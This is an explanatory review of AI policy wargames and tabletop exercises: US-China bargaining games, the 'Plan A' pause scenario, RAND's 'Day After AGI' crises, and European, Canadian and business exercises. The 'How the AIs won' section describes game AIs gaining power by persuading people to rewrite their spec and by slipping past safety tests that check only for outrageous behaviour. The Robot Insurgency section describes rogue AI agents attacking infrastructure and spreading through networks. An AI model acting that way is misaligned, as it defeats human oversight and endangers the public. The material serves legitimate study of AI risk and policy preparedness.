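The player attributes the difference to leverage. The United States has more computing power and more influence over other countries. If negotiations fail, it can keep racing and probably win, though it would have to accept some risk that AI takes over. China's prospects without a deal are much worse, so it has reason to accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future.

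An example with invented numbers illustrates the asymmetry. The future is worth 100 points, the United States will win the race if it continues, and an AI takeover leaves everyone with nothing. A president who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent values racing at 40 points. A safe pause followed by an even split is worth 50, so this president proposes one, and China accepts because it expects nothing from losing the race. A president who puts the chance at 10 per cent values racing at 90 points and rejects the same split. China could offer a deal that leaves the United States with 95 points, but that would mean accepting the American dominance it set out to avoid. The result depends mostly on how likely the leading country thinks a takeover is. Even if China put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power and was ahead on safety, it would have little to offer an American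 government that did not believe in the risk.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and an organiser wanted to try again with China pressing for a deal much earlier. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Each variant was run only once, and the AI's goals came from a random draw, so luck may explain some of the contrast. The bargaining argument would still be reasonably strong without these runs.

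Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises a plan, similar to the American-led pause, that the AI Futures Project published later. Under the plan, China would gain access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. In the first variant of the exercise, the US player's instructions had largely dealt with American reluctance before play began.

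### How the AIs won

In the China game, the AIs gained power mainly through persuasion, and they did so early, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, anyone who wants strategic influence needs AI advisers, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own aims.

An AI with bad goals can look safe if it lets people correct it and obeys its "spec", the document in which its developer sets out how it should behave. But if the AI can influence the people who write the spec, they may gradually rewrite it to suit the AI, which then obeys the new version. The player was unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games, where a person has to decide when an argument succeeds. They still concluded that developers should take more care to prevent AIs from having undue influence on their users.

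The AI in this game sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they checked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would not have shown. The player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion and thought the difficulty was building realistic environments for them. This is weak evidence, since one person decided how the AI would behave and another decided what the tests would catch, but it describes a gap in testing specifically enough for companies to check.

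One of the AI's goals was to follow the spec, so the group used OpenAI's actual document as a reference. The AI gave first priority to principles such as human rights and second priority to its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). When a power struggle broke out inside one American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt. AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict.

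OpenAI's data centres ran about 20 per cent of all the AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs had roughly 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. In one phase the public could also use the most advanced models, but this didn't change the outcome.

At one point, non-nuclear missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres. That made Taiwan more important, because newly made chips became a larger share of the world's supply. As a made-up example, if the world has two years' worth of chip production, another month of output adds about 4 per cent. If three quarters of those chips are destroyed, the same month's output adds about 17 per cent, so whoever controls the factories can catch up much faster. The player noted that a new kind of AI that needed different chips could have a similar effect without any missiles.

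### Testing a policy by writing the story

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies. In October 2025, its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argued that many proposals for handling AGI fail when somebody tries to write a plausible scenario in which they improve the world. The project asks anyone with a proposal to write such a scenario, and to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every party has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

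For example, if the goal is to beat China to AGI, the writer has to say what the United States does with its lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China catches up, and each leads to a different story. The goal "win the race" leaves open which one its supporters have in mind. The post also considers legal liability for AI companies. If OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is dangerous and DeepCent is two months behind, it is hard to write a next chapter in which the threat of lawsuits solves the problem. According to the post, liability could still help with other dangers, or as part of a larger package.

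The authors found a gap in their own plan this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and say that this changed their actual policy priorities.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The post also warns that a vivid story can make its writer overconfident, and that a policy has to work in other plausible futures. A reader objected that governments do not reliably follow their interests, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The post allows for irrational behaviour if the writer explains it, but asking "is the world in equilibrium?" is much less useful when a government acts on impulse.

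According to the post, tabletop exercises help because they produce scenarios that are roughly in equilibrium, with each player pursuing the interests of a role. This is an advantage over a lone writer, who can forget that the other side wants to cheat. But the equilibrium is only rough, because players who have half an hour for several months of events will miss moves that their real counterparts would find. In the China game, Kokotajlo thought that China had missed better options, so by the post's definition that run was not in equilibrium.

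### Plan A

This work led to a scenario published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario has the United States make only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart it.

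The plan is for a deal that works even if both sides try to cheat:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make them, so this is the easier part.
- They trace the chips that already exist, using sales records and the electricity demands of large data centres. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent.
- They move these chips into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect.
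- AI progress then continues under a shared limit on capabilities, which rises for both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make anything stronger safe.

The authors calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The two countries therefore have to finish the safety work before hidden projects or better algorithms overtake it. The plan also has companies publish their AI research so outsiders can check it and other countries can catch up. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built under it, because otherwise the new race would start with far more computing power than the old one.

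Semafor reported objections to the plan from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that controlling data centres is not enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal limits on sharing such research. Kokotajlo's side argues that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that the plan already includes attempts to slow algorithmic progress. An author conceded that Plan S, a much longer halt that the scenario describes as an alternative, might be better than Plan A.

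The American-led game and Plan A both assume a US government wise enough to want the deal, so neither can show how to get such a government. They examine whether the rest would follow, and the Plan A team is much less confident about that than an easy win in one game might suggest. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, the team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. He has also changed his mind about the order of events, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow down as well.

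## What did officials ask for in RAND's "Day After AGI" crises?

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players have two hours to advise an American president about a crisis that has already begun. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who recommend what the president should do about a threat to the country. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Adviser.

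RAND concentrates on crises because it expects governments to make much of their AGI policy during them, when specific incidents force decisions. Smith and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to deal with AGI's effects mainly through policies adopted in advance, because those effects could be very large and are hard to foresee in detail. They think a government can still prepare by working out beforehand what it would need. In a discussion of RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of RAND similarly argues that the government should prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control over AI. Plan A, by contrast, needs two governments to act years before superintelligence arrives.

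### How a "Day After" exercise works

Before people worried about AGI, RAND used this method to study nuclear proliferation and then for *Strategic Information Warfare*, in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an invented crisis.

The AGI version takes ten to 16 players. They need no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat a scenario with different groups. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and unless the scenario specifies a change, the players assume that politics, technology and the weak points in computer systems are much as they are today. A player who is given the Treasury looks after the Treasury's interests but does not have to imitate the real secretary. The meeting then goes like this:

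1. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and they ask questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the president should aim for, which of the options prepared by the players' fictional staffs to recommend, and what might follow from each.
3. A second briefing moves the story on, and the players discuss it again.
4. The facilitator asks them to judge their earlier advice with hindsight.
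5. In some runs, the players also work backwards to what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage. RAND calls this backcasting.

RAND analysts who watched the discussion then go through the notes for the judgements the players' advice depended on, and for the capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared plans) the players wanted. The analysts also include needs that the discussion only implied. In one scenario, for instance, players asked whether the government could switch off only the most dangerous machines. The analysts inferred that the government would need to know which machines are in use across the country, and might also need shutdown switches and manual backups inside them. Some of the requests in RAND's reports are therefore the analysts' view of what would have answered the players' questions.

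By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players per run. RAND has since reported hundreds of simulations in *"Day After" AGI Games*, with players from governments, industry, universities and other countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's use of the method with cabinet-level scenarios in Europe. RAND's reports on three of its American scenarios, Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift, cover only 20 runs in total.

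### Two Moonshots: is the claim true, and does it matter who is first?

In Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs.

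The players first had to decide whether to believe the claims they heard. China's timetable made sense only if AGI was a year away, and the American company was asking for help based on its own claim. The players wanted the government to understand the most advanced AI, at home and abroad, well enough to check such claims itself. They also wanted the government to have an established way to work with the companies, so that their first serious conversation would not happen during a crisis.

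Even if a claim of AGI had proved true, the players would still have had to decide what counts as AGI. If AGI only has to match human abilities, the United States might have time to catch up after a Chinese success. If it must also be able to advance rapidly to superhuman levels, as some definitions require, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Predd and colleagues found that the players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

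Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this also determined how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make the military relationship with China less stable.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended holding back China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who put safety risks first were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. To speed up American companies, players often proposed investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

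Everyone in a run had heard the same briefing, so much of this disagreement must have come from beliefs the players already held. That is consistent with the two worried-government variants of the AI 2027 exercise, in which a pause came about only when the American government was the worried one. In Two Moonshots the split was among advisers to one president, which suggests that the choice between racing and bargaining could depend on who happens to hold a few posts when the crisis comes. Nobody played China, so neither camp found out how Beijing would respond.

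The players could have at least partly settled some of these questions before the crisis. They wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether a particular AGI would give its owner a durable lead, and what long-term advantages its use would bring. This assessment would help both camps, but a president would still have to decide how to weigh American power against a risk to everyone.

### Robot Insurgency: who attacked?

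The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that takes over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The government does not know who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

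RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with small changes between runs. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. Eleven of the 17 officials played in the last run, the only one made up entirely of officials. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The requests that came up in all four runs are therefore the safest to attribute to the officials.

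In every run, the players spent the first turn trying to work out who had attacked, because the answer changed what they wanted to do:

- If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, the players thought the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China.
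- If it was an AI that nobody controlled, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to cooperate closely on network security. A wrong guess could therefore waste time and might even start a war with the country whose help the United States most needed.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the decision. Suppose China and a rogue AI are the only suspects. The committee gains 10 points for the right response, loses 30 for the wrong one, and loses nothing by waiting for better evidence. Mobilising against China is then better than waiting only if the committee is more than 75 per cent sure that China did it. But if the committee would lose 10 points by waiting, because of further attacks, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

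In all four runs, players wanted to know what other attacks might come in the following days, and they said that uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. Faster attribution would reduce that uncertainty, and better defences would reduce the harm from waiting for evidence. Players in every run suggested that the government invest in analysing and attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted to be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

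While they waited, the players looked for no-regret actions, meaning in this case steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They named three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, such as those for command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

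Only the first and third make sense before an attack. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it, so it becomes a no-regret action only once there is good reason to think the attacker is inside. The players expected their emergency measures to have large effects on the economy and daily life, and asked for estimates of those effects, which nobody could give them.

### Robot Insurgency: what the players lacked

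Once the players in all four runs knew that the attacker was an AI, they wanted to fight it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives and psychology, partly to communicate with it. Many thought the government's current capabilities were inadequate for an attack on this scale, and that a rogue AI already this widespread might be almost impossible to stop.

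Smith and colleagues record how widely the players shared most of the requests:

| What players wanted | What they wanted it for | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks | Choosing between incompatible responses | All four |
| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure | Stopping the spread without switching everything off | All four |
| Means of attacking a rogue AI | Removing it from the systems it had entered | All four |
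| Backups for services such as finance, food and health care | Replacing systems too badly compromised to recover | All four |
| A back channel to China and plans for rapid diplomacy | Coordinating with other countries in time | All four |
| A plan for developing AI cyber defences during an attack | Countering attacks that use AI | All four, though not every player |
| A strategy for communicating with the public | Avoiding panic and guiding people who want to help | Two |
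| Secure communications | Coordinating when ordinary networks cannot be trusted | One |

The players also asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. They wanted rules of engagement too, which would set out in advance how the government may act against an AI that exists mainly in computer networks.

The number of runs in which a request came up is a poor guide to its importance. Only one of the four groups pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, but most of the other plans depend on communication. A back channel to Beijing, for example, is little use if neither side can be sure who is on the line.

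Shutting down selected machines was difficult. The players did not know which machines were most at risk, and to decide which infrastructure to protect or unplug first, they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies, some of them abroad, build and run most of the machines. In the two runs that worked backwards from the crisis to consider shutdown switches, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. An intruder may be able to disable a software switch, or use it to cause the shutdown that the government fears. Some players therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines.

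The government would also need private help to analyse the AI itself. Most people with the right skills work at AI companies, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. The players could not agree on whether the government should build its own team or arrange in advance to call on the companies. Relying on the companies would be quicker to set up, but the rogue AI might have come from one of the companies helping to investigate it.

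The two groups that discussed public messaging agreed that it was necessary but disagreed about what to tell people. Some players wanted civilians to join something like a civil defence effort, which might include destroying dangerous machines. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and could make the damage worse. A government can write most of a communications plan in advance, but in this case it would first have to decide what it wants people to do.

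At least some players in every run thought that only AI-enabled defences could keep up with AI-enabled attacks. They wanted a plan for developing and deploying such defences quickly, even during an attack. But in the scenario the country is already trying to contain AI agents that have escaped control, and a hurried deployment would give another AI system access to the same critical networks. The plan would therefore need a way to establish that the defending AI is trustworthy.

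### Viral Uplift: restrict the models or pursue the people?

In Viral Uplift, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the scenario ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026).

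The players' advice again depended on their diagnosis, this time of what AI had contributed to the attack. If AI is a "force multiplier", it makes existing kinds of biological attack easier or more frequent, and the government mainly needs more of the defences it already has. If it is a "game changer", it may let a small group make weapons that used to require a state laboratory, and watching the few known programmes would then no longer be enough.

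Players also debated a related question, whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restrictions could cover users unknown to intelligence agencies, but they would hinder medical research and commercial work and do little about a model that malicious users already have. Targeting particular groups would leave scientists alone, but it would work only if the agencies identified those groups in time. Players also discussed how serious a biological threat would have to be before the United States escalated, and how the country could deter such a threat.

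The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for ways to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work. According to a second-hand summary on ThinkTankWeekly, a site that digests policy reports, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible. Players consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, cooperation with companies and better threat detection, according to the same summary, though they also saw a need to restrict access to AI and target malicious actors.

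Disease surveillance is an attractive first choice for a divided committee because members can support it without settling their argument about AI. Detecting a new disease early is useful whether the virus came from a hostile state, a careless laboratory or nature. That makes surveillance a stronger no-regret investment than most of the measures in Robot Insurgency. But it only detects an outbreak after people or animals have begun to fall ill, so a government that funded nothing else would still have to decide how to prevent outbreaks.

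### Cyber Surprise and the study of AI-enabled attacks

A fourth scenario, Cyber Surprise, is about a sudden Chinese lead. In 2025, Girven listed it among the subjects of upcoming reports, but RAND does not seem to have published the results. They would complement Two Moonshots, in which players must judge a Chinese plan and an American claim before anyone has demonstrated a lead.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a separate RAND study, examines AI that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. It assumes that malicious users will get such systems, although nobody knows exactly when or how capable the systems will be. It offers officials questions to work through when choosing a response, which could include diplomacy, law enforcement, financial or trade measures, military and intelligence operations, and work with private companies.

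Their recommendations overlap heavily with the requests in Robot Insurgency. Hodgson and colleagues want more people in government who understand AI and have access to it, more resilient infrastructure, responsible use of AI in cyber defence, and further wargames. The overlap gives those requests some support, but the two sets of results are hardly independent, because the same organisation produced both within a month of each other. The study also adds a practical way to use the time before attribution. Officials can work through the questions during that time, so that they will already know which facts would change their choice of response.

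### What recurred from one scenario to the next

Smith and colleagues planned to combine the results of different scenarios to find capabilities useful in several of them. RAND does not appear to have published such a synthesis yet. The closest thing is a sentence in RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, which says a common finding of its research is that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. This is also the conclusion a crisis exercise is most likely to prompt.

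In all three published scenarios, the players wanted the government to know more about AI than it does now, whether to test a company's claim to have built AGI, trace an attack, or follow the spread of AI-enabled weapons. Each scenario also involved the private companies that have the models, the skilled staff or the affected networks. Girven mentions that Two Moonshots also revealed a need for rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act at short notice. Both needs came up again in the cyberattack scenario.

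Requests about China were much less consistent across the exercises. Some players in Two Moonshots wanted to outpace China, while every group in Robot Insurgency wanted its help once the attacker turned out to be an AI. A back channel is one of the few measures that fits both situations, because a government can use it to warn a rival or work with a partner. It would cost less to set up than most of the other measures requested, but governments racing each other may not trust what they hear on it.

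Players could request capabilities without giving anything up, so their lists are a poor guide to which capability a government should buy first. Smith and colleagues proposed testing the capabilities in later runs of Robot Insurgency. Some players could start with the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or with better protected infrastructure, and others could receive a finished playbook to criticise. If groups that know who attacked them still cannot agree on a response, attribution was not the main obstacle. RAND has not reported results from any such runs.

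## What did exercises for other governments, businesses and campaigners find?

Most governments have no influence over a leading AI company and little bargaining power with the US or China. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, explored part of this problem in a 2026 exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The players start with influence over the company whose AI is causing the damage, but that influence loses most of its value halfway through.

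The organisers drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by experts from many countries. They used RAND's "Day After" format in three sessions, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members.

### A national champion and its open rival

In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards.

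Unlike the American players in Robot Insurgency, the European players first had to decide whether they faced an emergency, because criminals attack computer systems every day. Shamir and colleagues found that the players spent time debating this that they could have spent responding. The players wanted governments to agree in advance on what makes an AI incident a national crisis. For example, a government might decide that attacks on five hospitals in a week count as one. This rule would shorten the debate, but it would not trigger a response if criminals emptied bank accounts instead.

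The players then had to deal with a company that their government had promoted and that was now a strategic asset. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it and accepting political and economic damage. The players also could not reliably measure FlowGPT's risks themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. These two problems make each other worse, because a minister who would rather not act can accept a reassuring assessment from the company, and nobody in government has the evidence to contradict it.

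The players therefore wanted technical staff who could evaluate AI independently, and wanted developers to share information with government regularly. They saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to obtain that information. The scenario created this conflict of interest. A government that had never funded the developer would find it easier to act, but would have less to threaten the developer with.

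Protecting critical infrastructure was another main subject. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not tell what to protect first. On public messaging, the players found specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk more useful than either a broad warning or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. The remaining issues were the misuse of open-weight models and how to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to pay for lasting preparations. (Shamir and colleagues put the number of dominant issues at six but list seven.)

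### What still works once the model is open

The second turn greatly weakens every measure that relies on FlowGPT's developer. The government can still make the company check its customers, cut off suspicious accounts or hand over information, but the criminals can move to the other model. That model's developer cannot recall the copies, and people who run a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. Some of the players' proposals for protecting infrastructure have the same weakness, because they involved restricting access to the AI model. Others, such as simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points, do not depend on which model the attackers use.

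Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a month and limits on FlowGPT stop 80 of them. Better defences that defeat half of the rest prevent 10. If the open model then appears and three quarters of the blocked attackers switch to it, the limits stop only 20 attacks, and the same defences prevent 40 of the other 80. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government should not judge defences by what they add while access controls are working. Defences also take a long time to build, so a government that waits for the open model before starting will not have them ready when the access controls weaken.

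Limits on the first model are still worth having if they gain time, and the amount depends on how soon a comparable open model appears. Independent evaluation also remains useful. It becomes easier in one respect, because government experts can download the open model and test it without permission, but they can't use the results to make its developer withdraw it.

An open model also spreads across borders more easily than any government can extend its authority. The players concluded that they needed international cooperation and that negotiating it during the crisis took too long. They wanted governments to agree in advance on frameworks that could be activated quickly. Nobody played the allies who would have to sign up, so the sessions do not show what those allies would want in return.

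### Canada's five futures

Canadian officials considered more distant futures in which other countries may have superintelligence. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

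In this scenario workshop, participants discussed what several possible futures would mean for security. Nobody played an opponent trying to defeat their proposals.

The organisers built the futures from three uncertainties, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain. AI progress could follow any of five paths by 2030, from a stall to superintelligence. Users might or might not be able to control the resulting systems reliably. There could be many developers at the frontier, a few close competitors, or a single leader. That gives 30 combinations, of which the organisers chose five:

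| Future in 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little more capable than in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, and mostly under its users' control | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War that AI fights or sets off | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
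| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | The end of humanity | Cooperate internationally to stop anyone building one |

Superintelligence appears in three of the five futures, although it accounts for only six of the 30 combinations. The organisers favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them. They also left out futures that stop at AGI, reasoning that a developer could run many copies of such a system at high speed and soon have something far stronger. International cooperation is the main response in the three superintelligence futures, so its prominence in the results is due in large part to which futures the organisers chose. Including more futures in which AI progress plateaus would have put more weight on domestic adoption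 and regulation.

The selection of futures is defensible for a security exercise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a government would be irresponsible to have no plan even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 per cent. They think it highly unlikely that humans could control a superintelligence built that soon, but they included two futures in which humans do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Both of those futures turn out to be dangerous. The organisers already considered the stall unlikely, and it has become harder to imagine in its original form because AI has improved a great deal since March 2025.

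### Recommendations that pull against each other

The main recommendation was that governments should start preparing now for the whole range of futures, including one in which a company or a state builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also raised more specific measures:

- Limit the development or spread of AI that would greatly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and where necessary strengthen defences against cyber and biological weapons.
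- Make AI more reliable and encourage people to adopt it, while dealing with fears about jobs.
- Identify areas, such as the launch of nuclear missiles, in which governments may need to restrict the use of AI.
- Negotiate arms control between the leading AI powers, and consider protocols that would make sabotage and retaliation predictable enough to prevent sudden escalation.
- Create checks that stop a chief executive, a political leader or a country from using AI to take control.
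- Prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

Some of these measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. Reliable AI is safer to use, so more people adopt it. In Precarious Precipice, wide adoption gradually leaves people without a role, as competition pushes companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists requires securing them against theft and restricting access to chips. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list both among the forces that leave fewer developers at the frontier, which makes Hyperpower more likely. A government that tightens security therefore has a reason to work on the checks against concentrated power at the same time.

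Canada could do some of this on its own, such as protecting its power grid, improving the detection of new diseases or choosing which public decisions AI may not make. It could not negotiate arms control on behalf of the United States and China, or decide who controls an American company. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that avoiding the worst outcomes will probably require cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. They advise other governments, if the AI powers are unwilling, to lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later.

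That is a much more practical goal for a country like Canada than joining the race. Its officials could work on definitions of dangerous capabilities, draft inspection rules and build a group of willing states, all without American or Chinese permission. But the agreement would do little about superintelligence until the countries able to build it had joined.

There seems to be no published account of a comparable exercise held in Asia, or of one in which American and Chinese officials played together. This is a serious gap, because most of the scenarios depend on what the Chinese government would do. In the published games with a Chinese team, Western players usually decide whether China signs, cheats or attacks. In a joint exercise, each side could at least say which of its supposed reactions it found absurd, though neither government's secret plans would be revealed.

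### What businesses could do without waiting for a law

RAND has also run exercises about people outside government. In its Business and Civil Society scenario, players act as business and civil society leaders dealing with challenges from AI. In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combine observations from five RAND exercises with published research and practitioner interviews. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time, since private firms do most of the advanced work and the technology changes faster than regulation.

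They looked for actions feasible under existing law and market conditions. The companies closest to the danger, including AI developers and cloud providers, could set up separate risk teams, create formal ways to raise an alarm, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A small firm that only uses AI could start by naming a responsible executive, listing where it uses AI, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure that a person can overrule the system on important decisions.

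Other organisations can affect how much developers gain from safety. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business with them. Employers, unions, philanthropies and local organisations could prepare for job losses, retrain workers and give people credible information about AI. The list and the human override would help a company that loses an important AI service, whatever the cause, so these basic steps are easy to recommend.

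The pressure on developers is more doubtful. If a hospital network refuses to buy any model without a safety case, a developer that wants the contract has a reason to write one, but this only works while customers can buy from someone else and enough of them insist. It also has no effect on criminals, who will download an open model whether or not it has a safety case. The European officials also saw public purchasing as a way to get information from a developer, and it would have the same limits.

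These recommendations can only be treated as proposals. Cibralic and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence, so agreement among those sources does not show that players in the games chose safety when it meant giving up something else. The company teams in Intelligence Rising had that choice, and they mostly praised safety but assigned their talent to getting ahead.

### Companies rehearsing a public revolt

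Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to the October Axios report *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

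OpenAI said that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which they do not treat as inevitable. Its statement does not mention a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. No company has published who plays, how the sessions work or what they have found, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies' plans are any good, although they can learn what the companies fear.

The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down, and they expect this to be difficult. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download many open models. Curi describes a case in which a hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. An American shutdown would have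 interrupted the attempt to sell the data, but perhaps not the theft. The European players faced a similar problem in their second turn.

Most of the companies' planning concerns Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to educate members and shape the policies that leaders will turn to after a disaster. Such preparation isn't improper, and legislators will need technical advice, but the companies will also have the best information about what went wrong and the most to lose from a strict law. A legislature without its own experts would be in much the same position as the European cabinets that had only the developer's account of FlowGPT.

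### Animal campaigners in a race between superpowers

Campaigners have even less control over AI than a small government does. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a three-hour, four-round game about what advanced AI might do to their work. Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the game from the AI 2027 exercise with early guidance from the AI Futures Project. The players, mostly in pairs, played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media.

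The game's scenario began in January 2029. China was introducing "Golden Wing", an AI system for managing caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

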